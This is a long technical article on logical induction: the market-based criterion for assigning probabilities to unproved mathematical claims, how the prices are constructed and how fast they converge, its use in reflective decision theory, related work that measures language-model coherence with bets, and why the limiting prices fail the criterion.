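# Open problems in logical induction and its use in reflective decision theory

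## What a logical inductor is and what its authors left open

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has neither proved nor refuted. This is a form of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed or proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. The paper treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical sentences. A logical inductor is a sequence of price lists against which no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

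The five authors prove that a computer program can produce such prices, and from that single demand they derive most of the properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of guessing in mathematics. The program is far too slow for practical use, but it is interesting for what it makes precise. Part of that interest is for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because an agent that knows its own program faces a mathematical question whenever it asks what that program will do.

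### Why the probability axioms leave no doubt about π

The definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7, but someone who has not calculated that digit can still be unsure. Looking at the coin would settle a hidden coin toss, but only more calculation can help with the digit. The natural probability to assign is about 10%. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes the same point with the 10^100th digit, which nobody can compute in a reasonable time, and adds that no theorem justifies the 10% either. Whether π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence, is an open problem.

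The standard axioms forbid this 10%. If the claim, φ, is true, then arithmetic proves it, and so also proves "if 1+1=2, then φ". When A implies B, the rules of probability don't allow A to be more probable than B, so anyone who obeys them must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation shows that φ must have probability 0. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the observation back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

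Yuan gives the general version, a theorem he credits to the logician Haim Gaifman. If an assignment of probabilities to sentences obeys the probability axioms and gives probability 1 to everything in some theory, it amounts to a probability distribution over the theory's models, the mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. A provable sentence holds in every model, so it gets probability 1. Only sentences that the theory leaves undecided can be uncertain, and claims about particular digits of π are not among them.

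One repair is to apply the rule about implications only after somebody has proved the implication. That avoids the absurdity but doesn't answer the original question of what probability to assign before then.

The classical defence of the axioms suggests a better repair. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner who violates them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the reasoner would accept and that together lose money whatever happens. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shortened version of the 2016 paper, repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that a bookmaker can run such a book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. To be immune to every Dutch book, a reasoner would thus have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. Logical induction instead limits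 the bookmaker to betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly.

### The market and the criterion

Logical induction uses two sequences that each advance one step a day. The first, the deductive process, publishes a finite list D_n of sentences on day n, and each list contains the one before. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The second sequence, the market, gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 on day n. A share of φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.75 is treated as a probability of 75%.

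Judging whether a bettor is winning requires valuing shares in sentences that are still undecided. The theory does this with plausible worlds. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". This test is deliberately weak so that a reasoner with finite resources can check it. For example, a world in which a certain digit of π is 7, one in which it is 3, and one in which it is both each remain plausible until D_n rules them out.

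A trader is a betting strategy. For each day, it lists sentences and the number of shares of each to buy at that day's price, where a negative number means selling. These numbers may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, for a reason that the self-referential sentence below illustrates. The program that writes out the strategy for day n must run in time polynomial in n. One simple trader buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" in proportion to the gap between their prices, and sells the other.

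Now add up all of a trader's cash and shares through day n, and value the total in every world that is plausible on day n. Do this for every n. The trader exploits the market if the resulting set of values,

{ W(T_1 + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n },

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here T_i stands for the trade on day i and W(…) for its value in the world W.

Suppose a market prices the sentence "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process outputs the sentence on some day t, the trader has lost 50 cents per share in some plausible worlds. From day t onwards, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader's worth grows by 50 cents a day. Its losses never exceed 50 cents times t, so its worth is bounded below but not above, which means the trader exploits the market.

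A trader can profit even if none of its bets ever pays out. Suppose the theory can prove "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least ten dollars in every remaining plausible world. A market that keeps offering these prices loses without limit, so the criterion constrains the prices of undecidable sentences too.

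A trader exploits the market only if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A trader might buy ten shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with a hundred, then a thousand, and so on. It can profit every round and still not exploit the market, because the amount it could lose while holding the shares grows without limit in some plausible worlds.

A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. "Efficiently computable" here means computable in polynomial time. This choice is convenient but has no deep significance, and Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a stricter limit would give a less capable inductor with a better running time. We can expect such a market to behave well because, if its prices ignored a mathematical pattern that a fast program can detect,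 a trader could profit steadily by betting on that pattern.

### A sentence about its own price

The prices on day n have to withstand trades that depend on those same prices. This circularity can cause problems, as with a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. Gödel's diagonal lemma, the standard tool for making a formula refer to itself, produces such a sentence for each day.

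If today's price of χ is 40 cents, χ is true, and a buyer gains 60 cents a share. If the price is 60 cents, χ is false, and a seller keeps the 60 cents. χ is also false at exactly 50 cents, and the seller keeps the 50 cents. So a trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would profit at any price.

Continuity excludes this trader. A permitted trader that buys one share at 49 cents and sells one share at 51 must trade nothing at some price in between, so the market can settle on that price. In effect, traders see prices only to a finite precision, and none of them can switch from buying to selling at an exact threshold. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(χ_n) tends to 0.5, where χ_n is the version of the sentence for day n. If the threshold of 0.5 is replaced by any other rational number strictly between 0 and 1, the price tends to that number.

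The price ends up so near the threshold that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. If the threshold is 0.8, the price must look about 80% likely to land just below it and 20% likely to land just above, because any other odds would give a trader a reason to buy or sell. After day n, anyone with enough computing power to look up that day's price precisely can decide the sentence.

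### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues build their inductor by combining all efficient traders into one and then finding prices at which that trader makes almost no profit.

"Logical Induction" first needs a list of the efficient traders. No general test can identify the programs that run in polynomial time, so the paper lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, the kth program runs for at most the number of steps given by the kth polynomial at n. If it outputs a valid trading strategy in that time, the kth trader uses that strategy. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others.

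"Logical Induction" then defines, for each trader and each whole number b, a copy of the trader that can never lose more than b dollars. If the original trader's worth has already fallen to minus b dollars in some world that was plausible at the time, the copy stops trading for good. Otherwise it makes the original's trade, scaled down if necessary so that it can't lose more than the rest of its budget in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has, by definition, some bound on its losses. A copy with a budget above that bound never has to scale down its trades, so it exploits the market too.

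The third step merges the copies into a single trading firm. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins only on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite. Since no copy can lose more than its budget, the weighted losses total at most two dollars, the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If one copy gains without limit, the firm receives a fixed fraction of that gain and loses at most two dollars on the other copies, so it gains without limit too. Defeating the firm is therefore enough to defeat every efficient trader.

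The last step is to set the day's prices, given the firm's known strategy. One rule for adjusting prices adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy at current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The firm's trades are continuous in the prices, so the rule is too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences that cost a full dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so its trades can't make money in any world.

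An exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program searches through lists of rational prices until it finds a list at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm then gains less than one dollar over all days, so it does not exploit the market, and hence no efficient trader does. Oscar Cunningham explained in a comment under Yuan's post that the algorithm quotes the firm, which he called a "super-bookie", the odds at which the firm does not want to bet.

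The search for prices does not use the published theorems, which affect prices only indirectly, through the traders' budgets. As the deductive process publishes more theorems, some worlds stop being plausible, and a trader whose only losses were in those worlds can use that part of its budget again. A trader that bet against what turned out to be theorems reaches its budget limit.

### What the criterion guarantees

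Let Γ be a consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic, whose consequences the deductive process eventually determines. The results below hold for every logical inductor over Γ, whether or not it comes from the construction just described. Several concern a sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, … that a fast program can write down, even though deciding them can be much harder.

For every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) converges to a limit P_∞(φ), since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability and define a distribution over all the consistent ways of completing Γ, with 1 for each theorem and 0 for each contradiction. The logical omniscience that caused the trouble with π therefore holds only in the limit.

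A slow procedure that gave every sentence the price 0 until a proof turned up could get this far with theorems alone. Provability induction separates a logical inductor from such a procedure. If every φ_n in an efficiently written sequence is a theorem, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, and if every one is refutable, it tends to 0, no matter how long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though Γ cannot prove this in general. For each particular input n, the claim can be proved by running the program, which may take vastly longer than n days. The price of the nth claim on day n still approaches 1. They compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

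The theorem on learned frequencies covers sequences that mix true and false sentences, and it resolves the puzzle about π. Let φ_n be the claim that the A(n)th digit of π is a 7, where A(n) grows so fast that nobody can compute the digit by day n. An efficient rule can select an infinite subsequence of these claims, or give them fractional weights, and it may use the market's prices as long as it depends on them continuously. If the share of true claims tends to the same number p under every such rule, the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, and the theorem implies that P_n(φ_n) → p. For the digits of π, p is 10% if no efficient rule can predict them better than chance, which is a plausible conjecture. Each individual price still goes to 0 or 1 later, once the digit is known.

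A stronger version of the theorem covers sequences in which the overall frequency never settles. Suppose that the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on the parity of one remote digit of π. The running share of truths then keeps swinging forever. If nobody can predict the digits, the price on day n still tends to 50%, although on some days the record of past forecasts would look very badly calibrated.

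Non-dogmatism applies to undecidable sentences. If Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) is above 0, and if Γ does not prove φ, it is below 1. In each case the gap is at least a fixed constant times 2^(−κ), where κ is the length of the shortest program that prints φ. So a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since the theory cannot prove its own consistency. But for any computable function f, the price it gives on day n to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows.

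All of this describes what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, even if every price is set to 0 on the 23rd day. The criterion therefore applies to the whole sequence of prices and guarantees nothing about any particular day. For example, it doesn't guarantee that a logical inductor will today assign 10% probability to a given value of the 87,653rd digit of π.

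### From prices to choices

Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm does not make decisions. Building an agent from it requires turning its prices into an expected payoff for each available action, and two of their definitions provide the means to do this.

The first is conditional probability. The price of φ given ψ is the usual ratio,

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ),

capped at 1, because early in its career a market may price "φ and ψ" above ψ. Conditioning behaves well: if one replaces all the prices of a logical inductor by prices given ψ, the result is a logical inductor over the theory with ψ added as an axiom.

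The second definition is that of an expected value. Let U be a quantity between 0 and 1 that some formula defines, such as the output of a long computation. Its expected value on day n is

E_n(U) = (1/n) · [ P_n(U > 0) + P_n(U > 1/n) + … + P_n(U > (n−1)/n) ],

which cuts the range into n equal steps and averages the prices of the claims that U lies above each step. Putting conditional prices into the same formula gives E_n(U | A = a), the expected value of U given that the agent's action A is a. The agent computes this number for every action and takes the action for which it is highest.

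Suppose the agent can either accept a ticket that pays one dollar if some remote digit of π is a 7, or decline and receive 30 cents. If the market has learned the frequency of sevens, and both actions have prices well above zero, then the expected payoff is about 10 cents given "accept" and 30 cents given "decline", so the agent declines. The agent's choice doesn't affect the digit, and whoever sets up the offer doesn't need to know how the agent thinks.

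A decision problem is reflective when the payoff depends on how the agent thinks. For example, another program may have run the agent's code to predict its choice, or the reward may depend on the price that the agent's own market gives to "A = a". Self-reference alone doesn't prevent accurate pricing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's prices for claims about its own current prices become accurate, except in borderline cases such as χ. They also prove a related theorem about the inductor's trust in its future prices.

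The difficulty is the condition "A = a". If the agent is a deterministic program, its action is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. "A = a" is true for one action, and Γ can refute it for all the others. Comparing the actions then means asking what would follow from a sentence that contradicts the axioms, which is a counterpossible question. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which observes that some deterministic decision procedures evaluate such counterpossibles about their own output.

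The theorem about conditioning does not help here, because adding a refutable ψ to Γ makes the theory inconsistent. From some day on, no plausible worlds are left in which to value a trader's holdings, so no trader can exploit the prices, and every sequence of prices counts as a logical inductor over that theory. A related problem appears at finite times. When the price of "A = a" is close to zero, dividing by it can turn small errors in prices into a large error in the conditional price, and the theorems guarantee only that the errors in the prices shrink. If the price is exactly zero, the 2016 paper sets the conditional price of every sentence to 1 for convenience. The agent would then expect the best possible payoff from an action that it is sure it will not take.

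Another mismatch is that traders must respond continuously to prices, whereas an agent that picks the option with the highest number switches abruptly when two numbers cross. If an agent acts exactly when the price of "the agent acts" is below 0.5, that sentence becomes χ.

### The authors' open questions

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted a theory of logical uncertainty to have. They designed their criterion to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and show that ten more follow. Another property requires belief in a universal claim to approach certainty as one checks all its instances, which no computable method that is coherent in the limit can satisfy. The other four remain open, as does the question of speed.

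- On convergence rates, they ask how the running time of an inductor trades off against the speed at which its prices approach their limits, knowing that no computable function can bound that speed for all theorems.
- On deciding what to think about, the question is how an agent could direct its computing power to the claims on which a choice depends, and stop once the right choice is clear.
- Counterpossibles need an account of what makes one answer better than another, given that in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, while a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false can sensibly reply that non-modular elliptic curves would exist.
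- The problem of old evidence is to explain how a long-known fact can support a newly invented theory, as the drift in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity, when Bayes' rule gives no credit for evidence that already has probability 1.
- Efficiency is the question of whether any method fit for practical use could keep the guarantees, since the published one finds its prices by brute-force search.

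"Logical Induction" calls the position on counterpossibles and old evidence "interesting but unclear". There is some reason to expect a theory of logical uncertainty to help at least with old evidence. The philosopher David Corfield, commenting under Yuan's post, imagines someone who is 50% sure of a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone, and who then learns that with the height set to zero it gives the correct area of a flat ring. This person already knew the ring's area, but not that the formula implied it. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass the test, their confidence rises to about 83%. An ideal Bayesian would already have known the implication and so could not have learned anything from it.

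In the 2017 version, Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that the way their inductor revises its prices is "not very transparent". They leave open whether there is a more principled account of how a single proof or inductive inference should change a probability.

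## How fast the prices settle

The price that a logical inductor gives each sentence eventually settles. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a trader that would profit if the price never settled. The same trader helps answer the harder question of when the price settles, because the published algorithm limits how much any trader can win.

### A trader that buys low and sells high

Suppose the price of a sentence φ never settles. Then for some p and some ε > 0, it falls below p−ε infinitely often and rises above p+ε infinitely often. If p is 50 cents and ε is 10 cents, a trader can buy one share when the price is under 40 cents, sell it when the price passes 60 cents, and repeat. Each round earns more than 20 cents, and the trader never risks more than the 40 cents it paid at the start. Its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market, which means the market is not a logical inductor.

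This trader switches abruptly at 40 and 60 cents, which the continuity rule forbids. The version in the full proof begins to buy at 45 cents and places a full order at 40. It begins to sell at 55 cents and has sold everything by 60. If H is the fraction of a share it held the day before, its order for the day is

(1 − H) · B − H · S,

where B rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the price falls from 45 to 40 cents, and S does the same as the price climbs from 55 to 60. At 42 cents, for example, the trader buys 60% of what it still lacks. Its holdings always stay between zero and one share, so it can't run up larger and larger bets. Every fraction of a share now changes hands at least 5 cents on the profitable side of 50. A full round moves one share in and one share out, so it earns at least 10 cents.

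The proof works however long the trader has to wait, so it shows that the price converges to a limit but not how soon. The price could stay at 39 cents for a million days, jump to 61, and stay there for a billion more.

### No computable bound covers every theorem

No computable function f(φ, ε) can give, for every theorem φ, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1−ε. Garrabrant and colleagues show that such a function would let a program decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

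The program runs two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds, and the second never does, by the definition of f. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1. If the limit is 97 cents, for example, the price is below 99 cents on some day after f(φ, 1/100), so the second search succeeds. A limit of 99.99 cents only requires a larger b, and the search tries them all. One of the searches therefore always succeeds, and the program correctly decides whether φ is a theorem. No such program exists for a theory that can represent computable functions, so f can't be computable.

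The argument relies only on a logical inductor's prices being computable, approaching 1 for every theorem, and staying away from 1 for every other sentence. Any other method with those properties has the same problem. The result concerns a single bound for all theorems, so some restricted family of sentences could still have a useful bound.

### What the published algorithm guarantees in finite time

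The criterion alone promises nothing about any particular day. The published algorithm does better, because its trading firm limits what each trader can win. The firm is never more than a dollar ahead, and it can lose at most two dollars on all its other copies, so the weighted gain of any one copy is below three dollars. Since the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), its actual gain is below

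3 · 2^(k+b) dollars

in every plausible world.

For the 20th trader with a budget of one dollar, this comes to 3 · 2^21, or $6,291,456. With the same budget, the first trader on the list could win at most $12, and the 40th about $6.6 trillion. These limits constrain prices because they apply to total winnings over all time. Suppose the 20th trader is the one that buys φ below 40 cents and sells it above 60. Its losses never exceed 50 cents, so a one-dollar budget doesn't restrict its trades. It wins 10 cents each time the price of φ makes a round trip, so the price can make at most about 63 million round trips after day 20, when this trader joins the firm.

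A realistic trader would come later than 20th in the list. If the list orders programs by length, a program of L bits comes after about 2^L others, so its limit is roughly 2 to the power 2^L. The limits are this large partly because of the chosen weights. The proof only needs the weights to have a finite sum, so the factor 2^(−k) could be replaced by 1/(k(k+1)), which also sums to 1 over all k. The limit for the 20th trader would then fall from $6,291,456 to $2,520.

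A more serious weakness, which changing the weights would not fix, is that a trader's money is tied up until its bets are settled. Suppose a fast program writes out theorems φ_1, φ_2, …, and the proof of φ_n takes 2^n days to appear. A trader tries to profit whenever the market prices these theorems below 90 cents. Until a theorem's proof arrives, the theorem is false in some plausible worlds, and the trader could lose its whole stake there. So the trader in the paper's proof never holds more than one unsettled share. If it buys its first share on day 20, the proof arrives on day 1,048,576. If it then buys that day's theorem, the next proof arrives on day 2^1,048,576, a number with more than 315,000 digits. The trader can't bet against any mispricing in between.

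The limit of $6.3 million therefore allows about 63 million such bets, each with a far longer wait than the last. The waits are even longer in practice, because the trader spends only a limited time each day checking which bets have been settled and may notice a proof late. A larger budget would let it hold several bets at once, but it would also raise the limit on its winnings. With a budget of ten dollars, the construction lets the 20th trader gain up to about $3.2 billion.

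### Digits it must know and digits it may guess

Provability induction guarantees that the price of φ_n on day n becomes accurate as n grows, even if the proof of φ_n comes much later. For every margin of error, there is some day N after which all these prices are within the margin. This is consistent with the limits above because the theorem puts no limit on the size of N.

After day N, however, the inductor is fast. Matching the nth sentence to the nth day is arbitrary, because a fast program that lists theorems can also list every second one, or those in positions 1, 4, 9 and so on, and the theorem applies to these lists too. The inductor therefore comes to price φ_(n²) accurately by day n, and the same holds with any other polynomial in place of n². A companion theorem shows that if prices follow such a pattern in the limit, they also stay close to it from day n onwards, with an error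 that vanishes as n grows.

A program can compute the nth binary digit of π in time polynomial in n. For each n, it can therefore write down whichever of "the nth digit is a 1" and "the nth digit is a 0" is true. These true claims form a fast list of theorems, so the price on day n of the nth claim in the list must approach a dollar as n grows.

The second sequence is the earlier one about whether decimal digits too far out to compute by day n are sevens. Presumably no fast program can write down the true answers, so provability induction doesn't apply, and the price on day n only has to approach 10 cents as n grows.

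The first demand can fairly be called excessive for a bounded reasoner. Nobody knows a pattern in the binary digits of π that would help to guess the hundredth from the first ninety-nine, so one would expect a sensible reasoner to give each digit a 50% chance of being 1 until it calculated that digit. A logical inductor cannot do this, because a trader that calculates digits would gain 50 cents a share from a market whose price stayed at 50%. The inductor must keep up with that calculation, and with every other polynomial-time calculation, even though it has found no pattern in π.

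One would have to limit the traders' running time so that they couldn't calculate the nth digit of π by day n, which would make the inductor less capable. Admitting only traders with short programs wouldn't help, because the program that computes π is short.

### How much computing fits into a day

The demand is so strong that no program can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. The market has to do more computing than any of the traders it is meant to withstand. If a program could compute the prices that quickly, a trader could run it before placing an order and find the price of χ_n, the sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. That price would settle whether χ_n is true, so the trader could buy or sell one share accordingly and gain at least 50 cents. It could repeat this forever, with one unsettled bet at a time. The continuity rule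 wouldn't prevent this, because the order is a fixed number of shares worked out in advance, not a response to the quoted price.

In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) studies the same kind of contest for a single asset. Given any program that always returns an exact position, he builds a computable series of prices on which that program never makes money. The price falls by a fixed percentage whenever the program is about to hold shares, and rises by the same percentage whenever it is about to bet on a fall. For example, if the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% a day, a program that holds one share on the first day, bets against one on the second and does nothing on the third faces prices of 100, 90, 99 and 108.9, and loses 19. Conversely, given a program that generates ever-changing prices, a trader can run it ahead of time and profit at every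 step.

Svozil presents this as a reformulation of known arguments, not a new impossibility theorem. It is also a weaker result than the existence of logical inductors. Each of his markets makes one chosen trader lose, and he points out that a trader who always buys and one who always sells can't both lose on the same price move. A logical inductor is a single market for all efficient traders, and it only has to keep their winnings finite. Svozil also observes that no computable function of a program's length can bound how long one might have to wait for an event that the program generates. This is essentially the same obstacle that makes the bound for theorems uncomputable, so it doesn't help establish a convergence rate.

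*Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, a short research post, has a more useful result about running time. It sketches a proof that if a logical inductor withstands polynomial-time traders, then the sequence of its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (the nth being day 2^(2^n)) withstands exponential-time traders, relative to the theorems published up to those days.

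Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit the thinned-out market, using at most c · 2^(n^c) steps on its nth day, for some constant c. We can then build a trader for the original market that copies the exponential trader's nth-day trades on day 2^(2^n) and does nothing on other days. A polynomial-time trader may use a number of steps polynomial in the day's number, which is enough for the copied trades. For example, if c is 3 and n is 10, copying takes at most 3 · 2^1000 steps, and the day's number is 2^1024. So the new trader runs in polynomial time and exploits the original market, which is impossible.

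The weaker inductor eventually produces every list of prices that the stronger one does, but much later. The stronger inductor's fifth list is the weaker one's list for day 4,294,967,296. Allowing the traders more time per day therefore partly amounts to renumbering the days. A claim that an inductor learns something "by day n" means little unless we also know how much computation a day allows, and any useful measure of speed would have to count the total computation.

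The containment holds because a market that withstands stronger traders also withstands weaker ones. It doesn't hold in reverse. A market may withstand exponential-time traders on the sparse days and have arbitrary prices on all the others, so its full sequence of prices need not converge.

### Smaller markets that a computer can run

None of this produces a usable algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a definite running time for theirs, because it depends on the order in which the program lists traders and tries out prices. The program also can't save time by permanently dropping traders from far down the list, because any of them might be one that exploits the market, and its gains would still be unlimited when scaled down to a tiny fraction.

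"Logical Induction" (2016) suggests that its method might be made practical, by analogy with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, yet practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors often work well. The paper proposes choosing a limited domain and a collection of very fast traders, then using a standard method such as gradient descent to find approximately stable prices. Whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns was untested in 2016.

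*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) comes fairly close to this experiment, but starts from a language model instead of a market. Dragonevskiy asks the model yes-or-no questions and treats its probability of answering "yes" as a price. Bettors may combine at most k logically related claims, with k as small as 2, and the score is the profit they can guarantee whichever claims are true. For example, if a model gives 70% to a claim and 50% to its negation, a bettor can sell half a share of each for 60 cents in all, pay out 50 cents whichever is true, and keep 10 cents. For a fixed k, a computer can check all such bets in polynomial time, but checking for complete coherence is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

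There are no successive days in this setup and no growing list of theorems, so it can't measure how fast prices converge. It does bear on whether small, fast bettors can improve a system's probabilities. Dragonevskiy reports five experiments, whose criteria he registered in advance:

- He first measured models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their answers were close to coherent within one question format. Bets across formats, or on a claim and its negation, locked in up to 15 cents per dollar staked, and the worst case was the largest model on facts it was unsure of.
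- Training against the best available bet cut the profit from negations by a factor of about a hundred. In half the runs, however, the model ended up with probabilities that carried no information.
- Adding a term that rewards calibration fixed this, and the model then met every registered criterion without losing accuracy on its task.
- A second, trained network could find profitable bets for itself, without a fixed list of patterns. The benefits carried over only partly to the 7-billion-parameter model.
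- Removing the bettor showed that it was responsible for the improvement across formats. On negations, calibration alone reduced the profit by a factor of about 2.4. The method also worked on a second family of models, Phi-3.5, and on a wording of negation that the training had not included.

In every run of the second experiment, training against bets on k claims carried over to patterns that involve more claims, although Dragonevskiy had predicted that it would not.

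The uninformative runs show that this kind of market lacks a source of settled answers. If a model gives 50% to every claim and to its negation, no one can exploit it by betting only on the logical relation between them. In logical induction, the deductive process eventually settles such claims, and a trader that learned which ones are true would profit from the market's prices. Dragonevskiy's logical bettors have no such process, so he had to add calibration separately. Even with calibration added, the model with 7 billion parameters had almost zero measured incoherence while being almost completely certain on most items, and he attributes part of its apparent coherence to this overconfidence.

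## The limiting prices fail the test that the market passes

A simple trader can exploit any market whose prices never change, including one that quotes from the first day the prices P_∞ that a logical inductor eventually settles on. This is true even though P_∞ looks better than any of the inductor's earlier prices, since it gives each theorem probability 1 and obeys all the axioms of probability.

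P_∞ is not strictly a market, because a market must be computable and the limiting prices for a theory like Peano arithmetic are not. But Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation for any sequence of price lists, computable or not, so we can still ask whether a trader could exploit P_∞ if someone could quote its prices.

### A tree of undecidable sentences

The trader needs a supply of sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute. The easiest case is a language with extra symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, … that the axioms don't constrain. Each symbol can be true or false, so together they describe an infinite string of bits. The claims "the first bit is 0" and "the first bit is 1" form the first level of a tree. Each claim splits in two according to the second bit, and so on. At depth m there are 2^m claims, and exactly one is true.

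Peano arithmetic has no spare symbols, but a similar tree can be built from its undecidable sentences. The researcher Sam Eisenstat pointed out a flaw in trees like the one whose first bit stands for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and whose second stands for "Peano arithmetic plus that claim is consistent". The second claim implies the first, so the string 01 describes no possible world, and a trader who bought it cheaply would have bought something worthless.

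His remedy is to use sentences that refer to their own provability. The sentence at each point in the tree amounts to "for every proof of this sentence from the theory and the choices made so far, there is a shorter proof of its negation". The logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that a consistent theory can neither prove nor refute such a sentence, so both branches remain possible at every step.

### A dollar that buys a thousand shares

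Exactly one claim at each depth is true, so the prices at that depth must add up to one dollar. If they added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each claim every day and gain 10 cents a day for certain. There are 2^m claims at depth m, so at least one of them costs 2^(−m) dollars or less, and one dollar buys at least 2^m shares of it.

The trader goes through the tree one claim a day. Each morning it sells whatever it bought the day before, then spends one dollar on the next claim. It reaches depth 10 on day 1,023 and finishes that level on day 2,046. At least one of the 1,024 claims at that level costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. On the day the trader holds that claim, it has at least 1,024 shares, so it is at least $1,023 ahead if the claim is true and one dollar behind if the claim is false.

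Because the prices never change, the trader gets back exactly the dollar it spent when it sells the next morning. It never has more than one dollar at stake, so its worth never falls below minus one dollar in any plausible world. Its best-case worth exceeds a million dollars at depth 20 and grows without limit as the depth increases. The trader exploits the constant prices because its worth is bounded below but not above.

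The trader also satisfies the rules on continuity and running time. It caps its purchases on day n at 2^n shares, because dividing a dollar by the price would fail if the price were zero. This cap is far higher than the argument requires.

This trader never makes any money. It is back to exactly zero each time it sells its shares, and its only gains are valuations of shares that it holds for a single day.

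A logical inductor withstands the same trader because its prices move. Suppose the trader pays a dollar for some shares and can sell them the next day for only 99 cents. Over a thousand such days it loses ten dollars, and if such losses grow without limit, the trader no longer counts as exploiting the market, whatever its gains on paper. Each price converges, but the market can never freeze all its prices, because the trader could then exploit it by starting the next day.

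### Two conditions in one criterion

The logical induction criterion seems to combine two requirements. The first is that no trader can make an arbitrage profit, meaning one that is the same whichever world is true. P_∞ fully meets this requirement because its prices are coherent. The second is that no claim can be so underpriced that a trader could accumulate unlimited profit in even one possible world by buying it.

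Garrabrant and colleagues use the ban on underpricing to prove that the price of an undecidable sentence doesn't fall to zero. Their trader starts with a dollar and buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. After ten purchases it has spent at most 99.9 cents and holds ten shares. If the price went to zero, the trader would end up with infinitely many shares for a dollar, which would be worth an unlimited amount in any world where the sentence is true.

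That trader keeps its shares, whereas the trader in the tree has large gains for only a day at a time. This suggests that the criterion is too strict about underpricing, and that a better definition of exploitation would ignore such temporary gains.

### Weaker definitions of exploitation

One proposal is to count a trader as exploiting the market only if the worlds in which its worth is unbounded have positive probability, according to some suitable measure. Always taking the lower-priced branch from the top of the tree gives an infinite string with probability zero, because the price at least halves at each step. No program can print that string either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list a set of sentences consistent with the theory, their limiting prices all stay above some fixed positive number. The prices of longer and longer prefixes of a string that a program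 can print therefore can't fall to zero. It seems harsh to fault P_∞ for losing money in a world that nobody could describe.

But the trader's worth is unbounded in every world, not only that one. Suppose the prices are those of fair coin tosses, so that every claim at depth 10 costs 1/1,024 of a dollar. The trader holds each claim for one day, so every world has a day on which the trader is $1,023 ahead.

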